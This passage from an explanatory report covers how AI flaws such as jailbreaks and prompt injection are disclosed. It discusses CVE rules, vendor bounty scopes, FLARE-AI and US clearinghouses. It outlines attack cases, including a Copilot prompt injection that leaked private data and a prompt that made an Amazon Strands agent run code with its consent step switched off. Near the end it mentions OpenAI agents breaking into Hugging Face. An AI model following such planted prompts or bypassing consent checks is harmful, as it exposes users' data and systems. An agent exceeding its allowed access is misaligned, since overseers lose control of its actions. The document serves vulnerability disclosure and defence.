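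Customers may still need to act after such a repair. If a flaw exposed stored conversations, a company might have to change passwords that its staff had pasted into them, or warn the people whose data had leaked. Under the 2024 CVE rules, a CNA should disclose a vulnerability and assign an ID if the vulnerability could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the supplier needs to act or assess the risk.

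Microsoft and Google each announced in 2024 that they would issue CVE IDs for critical flaws in their cloud services, even when users don't need to take any action. Microsoft issued CVE-2025-32711 for a prompt-injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and documents. An attacker could use the flaw to extract private data. Microsoft listed Copilot as the affected product, not the language model inside it, and fixed the flaw on its own servers.

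OpenAI's policy on server-side flaws may also conflict with the CVE Program's rule against basing CVE ID decisions solely on the type of technology, because the rule lists cloud services as an example alongside AI. The policy doesn't clearly break the rule, since the word "generally" leaves room for exceptions.

OpenAI's policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and "policy bypasses" separately from server-side flaws. A jailbreak would therefore get no ID from OpenAI whether the model runs on OpenAI's servers, as ChatGPT does, or on people's own computers. OpenAI still calls these problems "AI model safety vulnerabilities", so it seems to accept the word "vulnerability" but object to putting them in the CVE system.

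OpenAI's published refusal may even save a finder some time. When a flaw is already public, the 2024 CVE rules normally give the supplier 72 hours to respond before a Root steps in. The Root need not wait if the supplier has documented in advance that it will not assign an ID, as OpenAI's policy arguably does for jailbreaks.

### The CVE Program has not settled the question

The CVE Program has been discussing AI guidance since at least spring 2024, when its board and others held a workshop after a security conference. They applied the proposed new CNA rules to examples of AI "vulnerabilities". The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) for 17 April record their conclusion that there was no reason not to assign CVE IDs to vulnerabilities in large language models. That conclusion does not settle which model failures are vulnerabilities.

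The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) for 21 August describe harder cases that an AI Working Group took up that summer. The group considered whether poor output from an AI product deserves an ID, and how to treat a product trained on medical conditions that an organisation then uses for business, with poor results. It also needed a way to describe versions of services that change daily or more often.

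The group later surveyed its members on whether they would assign an ID in specific cases. The results were "surprisingly mixed", according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) for 22 January. The members had volunteered to work on the question, so other CNAs are unlikely to agree more closely without further guidance.

By October 2025, the group had a draft playbook for organisations that release AI products. It covered prompt injection and model deserialization bugs, in which loading a saved model file can run code hidden in it. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 1 October report the group's view that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. This is close to NVIDIA's position but weaker, because it allows that some flaws are in the models. The board was still discussing whether to publish a white paper or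 a blog post, and how to distinguish vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits.

CVE-2026-78379, an August 2026 record republished by CIRCL, is a good example of an application flaw. It concerns Amazon Strands Agents Tools, a package of tools for AI agents. One tool runs Python code and normally asks a person for consent first. An attacker could write a prompt that made the agent call this tool through the batch tool, with a setting that turned off the consent request. The attacker might then run any code on the agent's computer.

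The record lists the tools package as the product and an upgrade to version 0.8.5 as the fix. A model may still follow the same hostile prompt after the upgrade, but the prompt should no longer bypass the consent step. NVIDIA's approach works well here because the application had a specific protection that its developer could repair.

The CVE Program does not appear to have published a final version of the playbook. It has published notes from its July 2026 forum on AI, but that forum was about the growing number of bugs that AI finds in software.

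### What AI companies accept in practice

Companies have had to decide which reports to accept while the CVE Program works on its guidance. Piao and colleagues studied 264 AI vendors, chosen from product lists by the market research firm Gartner. They searched vendors' websites, bug bounty platforms and security contact files for any way to report a flaw, and found none for 96 vendors (36%). Of the other 168, only 48 (18% of the full sample) mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

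The following figures count how often those policies explicitly put a type of flaw in or out of scope.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model or its behaviour) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
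| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages are based on few cases. The 71% for prompt injection means 10 of 14 mentions, not 71% of AI companies, and the 27% for jailbreaking means 3 of 11. A handful of new policies could change the order of the middle rows. The contrast between the top and bottom of the table is clearer. Vendors defined some flaws by the security goal they broke, such as data access or system integrity, and 29 of the 32 mentions of those flaws were in scope.

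Piao and colleagues take this as support for the outcome view, and the figures fit it. Vendors readily accept reports that someone has read another customer's data but are much less willing to accept reports that a model said something it shouldn't. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be infeasible to prevent fully.

These policies are only indirect evidence about CVE IDs. A bug bounty's scope shows what a company will pay for, which can differ from what it considers a vulnerability. Anthropic, for instance, extended its bounty programme to jailbreaks to improve its safeguards, and a flaw does not get a CVE ID just because a company paid a bounty for it.

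Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles, two of which need some care:

- **Proactive (46 vendors, 17%).** These vendors clarify how they handle AI reports. Nine actively encourage them, and 29, including NVIDIA, add AI products or flaws to their ordinary policies. The other eight, including OpenAI, send AI issues to a separate channel without a reward, and typically do not treat them as security vulnerabilities.
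- **Silent (115 vendors, 44%).** These vendors accept vulnerability reports, but their own policies don't mention AI flaws. They may still fix them. The coding tool Cursor had no policy on AI flaws but patched one that let an attacker run code through prompt injection.
- **Restrictive (103 vendors, 39%).** Only seven of these explicitly refuse reports about AI. The other 96 are the vendors with no reporting channel for any kind of flaw, so their silence says little about their view of AI.

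Few vendors therefore reject all AI reports, and the main disagreement is over harmful content. About 5% of vendors accept reports on problems such as discrimination, toxicity and misinformation, although such problems made up 41% of the public AI incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to vendors in their sample. The incident database relies heavily on news coverage, which probably inflates that share, since journalists are more likely to report a chatbot's offensive remark than a flaw the vendor quietly fixed.

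### How many AI flaws already have CVE IDs?

In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into three groups: unrelated to AI, flaws in the AI supply chain, and adversarial attacks on AI. The system then matched the adversarial cases to a list of attack types from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

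About 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, were relevant to AI. Most of these (about 1.05% of all records) concerned traditional vulnerabilities, which leaves about 0.5%, or fewer than 700 records, for everything else. Classification errors matter a great deal for a group this small. If the agents had wrongly flagged just one in 200 of the records unrelated to AI, they would have produced over 600 false cases.

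Critics can cite the result as evidence that most AI vulnerabilities are ordinary software bugs, as NVIDIA and the working group maintain. But the numbers would look the same if CNAs were turning away reports about models, because reports that never get an ID don't appear in the CVE list.

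## Would a separate system for reporting AI flaws work better?

People still need somewhere to send reports that never get a CVE ID. Since 2024, researchers have designed reporting systems for all kinds of AI flaws, including those that involve no attacker. The US government has separately planned new bodies for sharing information about AI and security.

### Judging a model by its own description

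In 2024, Cattell and colleagues proposed Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, in which the developer declares a model's intent (what it is for) and scope (where it should work), and a flaw is behaviour that departs from this declaration. A finder does not have to show that anyone broke a security policy. Spring and colleagues left biased models outside security, but a recruitment model that marks down women would count as a flaw under this system if its developer had presented it as a fair way to rank applicants.

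This only works if the declaration is precise. Many developers already publish a model card, a short document on a model's purpose, training and test results. Coordinated Flaw Disclosure needs an extended card, detailed enough for someone to check a report against it. For example, a finder can test a promise that an assistant refuses at least 99% of requests for phishing emails, but can't measure a promise that it is "safe".

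If a model card promises that the model refuses 99% of phishing requests, a single bad answer can't disprove it, because the promise is about a rate. Suppose a finder makes 200 phishing requests and the model complies with three. A model that fails 1% of the time would comply with at least three in about a third of such tests. Thirty failures would be strong evidence that the promise is false. The choice of requests also matters. A jailbreak is a wording someone picked because it works, so its success rate reveals little about ordinary use, and it contradicts the card only if the card covers deliberate attacks.

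Developers and finders will sometimes disagree about whether a test was fair or whether the model card covers the case. Coordinated Flaw Disclosure gives these disputes to an independent panel, whereas a supplier that is a CNA usually decides first whether to assign a CVE ID. The developer still writes the card, though, and if it declares a narrow scope, others can report fewer flaws.

The organisers of the second Generative Red Team event tried the process at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) reports that hundreds of people took part. Participants received model cards stating intent and scope, and prepared statistical reports on a dedicated platform. A panel mediated disputes. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the trial showed that structured outside evaluation is feasible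 at scale. The paper doesn't say how many reports succeeded or whether the developer changed anything as a result, and Ghosh co-wrote both the paper and the original proposal. The trial is therefore good evidence that people can follow the process at an organised event, but weak evidence that it gets flaws fixed.

### Legal protection and an independent coordinator

In March 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* made a broader proposal based on three conventions from software security. Its 34 authors include Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Lauren McIlvenny. The paper recommends that outside evaluators submit flaw reports and that developers run disclosure programmes, which can also coordinate reports of flaws shared by many models. It also recommends that developers offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to pursue researchers who act in good faith.

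Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, explain that many researchers do not report the flaws they find, or tell one developer and overlook the others affected. Their group designed a standard flaw report and bounties for finding flaws, and drafted legal wording for developers to adopt. It also proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass reports to everyone affected.

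The safe harbour would protect people who report flaws, which a CVE ID does not do. Someone who tests a jailbreak has usually broken the developer's terms of use, and may lose their account or face a legal threat for reporting it. A company's promise not to ban or sue them would remove much of that risk, though a prosecutor could still bring charges.

The argument for an independent coordinator is that competition gives developers a reason not to share flaw reports with each other, and a neutral body has no such reason. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI companies share these reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. CERT/CC already acted as a neutral coordinator for the two jailbreaks of April 2025, so a new centre would mainly add coverage of flaws that CERT/CC doesn't treat as vulnerabilities.

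A clearinghouse for jailbreaks alone would be a smaller project. It would collect methods that work on several models and warn all their developers at once. Mozilla's 0DIN, a bug bounty platform for AI systems, already does something similar by coordinating between finders and vendors. The main difficulty would be deciding which jailbreaks are serious enough to include, since people constantly find new ones.

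Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, sets one possible threshold in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. It treats most problems with a model's safeguards as "behavioral flaws" and counts only the most severe as security vulnerabilities, which it warns developers about before publishing. These include universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, and weaknesses related to biological or offensive cyber capabilities. A role-play that yields one phishing email probably wouldn't count as a vulnerability.

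Transluce also requires that a security vulnerability have a specific and feasible technical fix. That makes sense as a rule about advance warning, because a warning is most useful to a developer who can act on it. It is awkward as a definition, because it would exclude a universal jailbreak with no known fix, even though Transluce gives universal jailbreaks as an example of a security vulnerability.

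### FLARE-AI and the existing forms

FLARE-AI, short for Flaw Reporting for AI, is the most developed of these systems. It is a free, open-source website where anyone can write one report about any general-purpose AI system and send it to several organisations. Its designers first compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that they differ widely in what they accept and how much information they ask for. The table shows six of the 12, with FLARE-AI for comparison.

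| System | Accepts | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Vulnerabilities, hazards, incidents | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents | 15 | 53 | No |
| CISA | Security incidents | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
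| FLARE-AI | Vulnerabilities, hazards, incidents | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, and eight have a process for coordinating with other organisations. Only CERT/CC's and Google's include a question about whether the finder has published the flaw or plans to, although people who receive reports called this information critical for deciding what to handle first. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and even more didn't know of CERT/CC.

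Between June and August 2025, the designers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Nine worked for AI developers, including NVIDIA, and two came from CERT/CC. Security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found. Finders wanted a short form, while recipients wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem. The designers compromised on a form with a few required fields and up to 30 in total, some of which appear only when earlier answers make them relevant. Most of the organisations were North American or European, which Longpre and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

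### From "vulnerability" to "flaw"

FLARE-AI's definition of a flaw is close to CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability. Both describe conditions or behaviours that allow someone or something to violate an explicit or implicit policy. CERT/CC's definition covers only security policy, while FLARE-AI's covers policies concerning "safety, security, or other undesirable effects from use of the AI system".

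This change avoids the argument over whether a developer's content rules are security policy. The jailbreak that yields a phishing email, the hidden instruction that leaks mail and the wrong dose of medicine all count as flaws. But "other undesirable effects" could cover almost any complaint, even that a chatbot is too wordy. Longpre and colleagues accept that deciding what to report involves value judgements about how AI should behave. The wide definition works for deciding which reports to accept but is little help in deciding which deserve action.

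The definitions of narrower terms are less useful. "Vulnerability" and "hazard" are both defined as "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident". The only difference is that security professionals commonly use the first word and safety engineers the second. In practice, the form separates them with a question about bad intent.

### One jailbreak report, step by step

Suppose someone finds that the phishing role-play works on three companies' chatbots. The form opens with three yes-or-no questions:

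1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the answer to the last question is yes, the report stops and the finder is directed to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The other two answers sort reports into four types. Longpre and colleagues don't say which answers lead to which type, but presumably harm with a possible attacker is a security incident, harm alone is a real-world incident, a possible attacker without harm so far is a vulnerability, and a report with neither is a hazard.

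The finder answers no, yes and no, so the form classes the jailbreak as a vulnerability report. The wrong dose would be a hazard, or a real-world incident if it had harmed a patient. The form treats the jailbreak as a vulnerability only because a criminal could use it, a much looser test than CERT/CC's or the CVE Program's.

Next, the finder supplies the six required items: a reporter identifier, the affected system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and a timestamp. The identifier probably doesn't have to be a name, since the designers made contact details optional after the consultation. Developers also want to know the exact version and how the finder accessed it. Anthropic's Claude, for example, is available in several versions and modes, through its own website and inside other companies' products.

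Once the finder has selected the three chatbots, the form shows links to their usage policies, so the finder can easily cite each company's rule against phishing. The designers renamed this part of the form "potential policy violations" because "policy violations" seemed to imply that the reporter had done something wrong. The finder can also add instructions for repeating the jailbreak, supporting files and a date for publishing the jailbreak.

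In the last step, the finder downloads the report in a format other software can read and chooses who receives it. The website suggests recipients based on the finder's answers. Here it would suggest the three developers and CERT/CC, the coordinator it lists for security vulnerabilities. Incident databases mainly receive reports of harm that has already happened.

CERT/CC's copy goes to VINCE, the online platform where CERT/CC receives reports and works on cases with vendors. Greg Strom of the Software Engineering Institute built the connection, according to Carnegie Mellon University.

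FLARE-AI can convert reports into a form suitable for a CVE request, with fields for damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Longpre and colleagues give prompt injection, model extraction and data poisoning as examples of flaws to report this way. They do not list jailbreaks, and the person who found the phishing role-play would have no damage to enter in those fields. CERT/CC would still have to decide whether a content rule is a security policy.

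A report to CERT/CC may also no longer reach the US government. According to CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon*, CISA's own platform, VINCE-NT, is due to launch on 17 September 2026, and all vulnerability reports to CISA must go there after 17 November. The older VINCE will stay open for contacting CERT/CC. It is unclear whether FLARE-AI will connect to the new platform.

### Little evidence of use so far

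FLARE-AI launched in July 2026 as a demonstration. Its designers describe it as a way to send one report to dozens of organisations, but according to Zhu and colleagues, only a few had agreed to receive reports directly at launch. For the rest, the website produced a file and a list of suggested recipients.

There appear to be no public figures on how many people have used FLARE-AI since then, or on whether any report led to a fix. The tests with security researchers revealed confusing terms and missing options, which the designers corrected. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether the system increases reporting or speeds up the handling of reports. For now, the evidence for their solution is much weaker than the survey evidence for their diagnosis of the problem.

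### US plans mostly concern ordinary software

The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), through which companies and agencies would share information about threats to AI security. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan assigned the work to the White House cyber director's office, the Department of Homeland Security, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In February 2026, Nick Andersen of CISA said that discussions were continuing and that he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

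A different body was set up sooner, after President Trump ordered the creation of an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the clearinghouse to coordinate scans for software vulnerabilities, confirm the findings, and organise repairs and the distribution of patches. In July, the White House (2026) launched it as Gold Eagle and announced that it had begun taking in vulnerabilities.

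The "AI" in the order's title mainly refers to the tools that find the bugs, and the order doesn't mention jailbreaks or other flaws in models. Even if a model counts as software, as Lai and Spring argued at CISA, a body built around scanning and patches is poorly suited to a flaw that scanners can't detect and patches may not fix. Carnegie Mellon's suggestion that FLARE-AI could become part of this reporting chain is therefore plausible for bugs in the software around a model, but less so for jailbreaks.

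Gold Eagle's role is also unsettled. It coordinates repairs but doesn't order companies to make them, and at launch the administration had not specified who would run it day to day or how it would work with CISA's existing programmes, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought that the government's promises were overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

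The White House has since set up an AI task force without CISA. Experts in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) say that leaving CISA out could hamper the task force's work with operators of critical infrastructure. On 12 November, the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks carried out with AI, which are distinct from flaws in AI models, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

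### Replacing CVE handling or feeding it

None of these designs would end the use of CVE IDs for AI products. Coordinated Flaw Disclosure comes closest to a replacement because it has its own definition, standard of evidence and panel. A finder could take a jailbreak through the whole process without anyone deciding whether it was a vulnerability. The Disclosure Coordination Center would route reports and could send security cases to a CNA. FLARE-AI feeds directly into CVE handling through CERT/CC. Gold Eagle handles the same kind of bug as the CVE Program, but it is unclear how the two will fit together.

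Fully replacing the CVE Program with FLARE-AI would mean losing a shared ID for each flaw. FLARE-AI gives every report its own ID, so two people who report the same jailbreak get two IDs, while the CVE Program aims to assign one. This loss matters little for a hosted chatbot that customers can't patch, but it matters more for a model that thousands of companies have downloaded, because each company needs to know whether its copy has the flaw.

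### More bodies, more reports and more copies

A new system could add to the confusion it is meant to reduce. Besides the 12 systems in the survey, there are now FLARE-AI, Gold Eagle and VINCE-NT, and AI-ISAC is planned. In August 2026, the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, added SAFE, a platform for sharing reports of AI incidents and near misses (Antipov, 2026, *Linux Foundation представила SAFE*). FLARE-AI's designers say they connect existing bodies rather than compete with them. That is a fair defence of a form, but sending a report to five organisations doesn't settle which one is in charge. Each could investigate separately, or assume that another is doing so.

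The volume and variety of reports are a more serious problem. *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026) describes machine-written reports overloading security teams and disrupting bug bounty programmes. A form with six required fields and many recipients would make such reports easier to send. Researchers consulted on FLARE-AI also warned that slightly reworded prompts could flood it with near-duplicates, and suggested software that detects duplicates by meaning rather than exact matching.

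Sorting reports by the finder's own answers only helps if those answers are right. Longpre and colleagues print a sample report about someone who extracted part of a model's weights. The report is marked as having caused real-world harm, though the flaw was found through testing. It also lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system, while the description names two older models, ada and babbage. A person would notice these discrepancies, but software that routes reports by their labels might send this one to incident databases as a case of harm.

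A central store of unfixed flaws would be valuable to attackers, and more so for jailbreaks than for most bugs, because the text that proves a jailbreak works can be used to carry it out. FLARE-AI reduces this danger by letting finders create and download a report without leaving a copy on its server, but recipients could still leak the report. If each of ten organisations had an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%. The designers plan to give developers the full technical details and incident databases only public information, which should help. Sending a jailbreak to fewer recipients would also help, but would leave some affected developers unwarned.

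### No power to make developers act

A developer can ignore a FLARE-AI report, and the proposed coordination centre would have no power over developers either. CERT/CC also has no power over vendors, but it can publish a vulnerability after 45 days whether or not the vendor has responded. FLARE-AI has no public disclosure process of its own, so any pressure from publication has to come from the finder or a recipient of the report.

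Some places legally require reporting, but the rules mostly cover incidents, and even then they leave large gaps. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* discusses a case in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Californian officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European Union, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. If a break-in at another company can fall below a reporting threshold, a jailbreak that hasn't yet harmed anyone is even less likely to trigger a legal duty to report.
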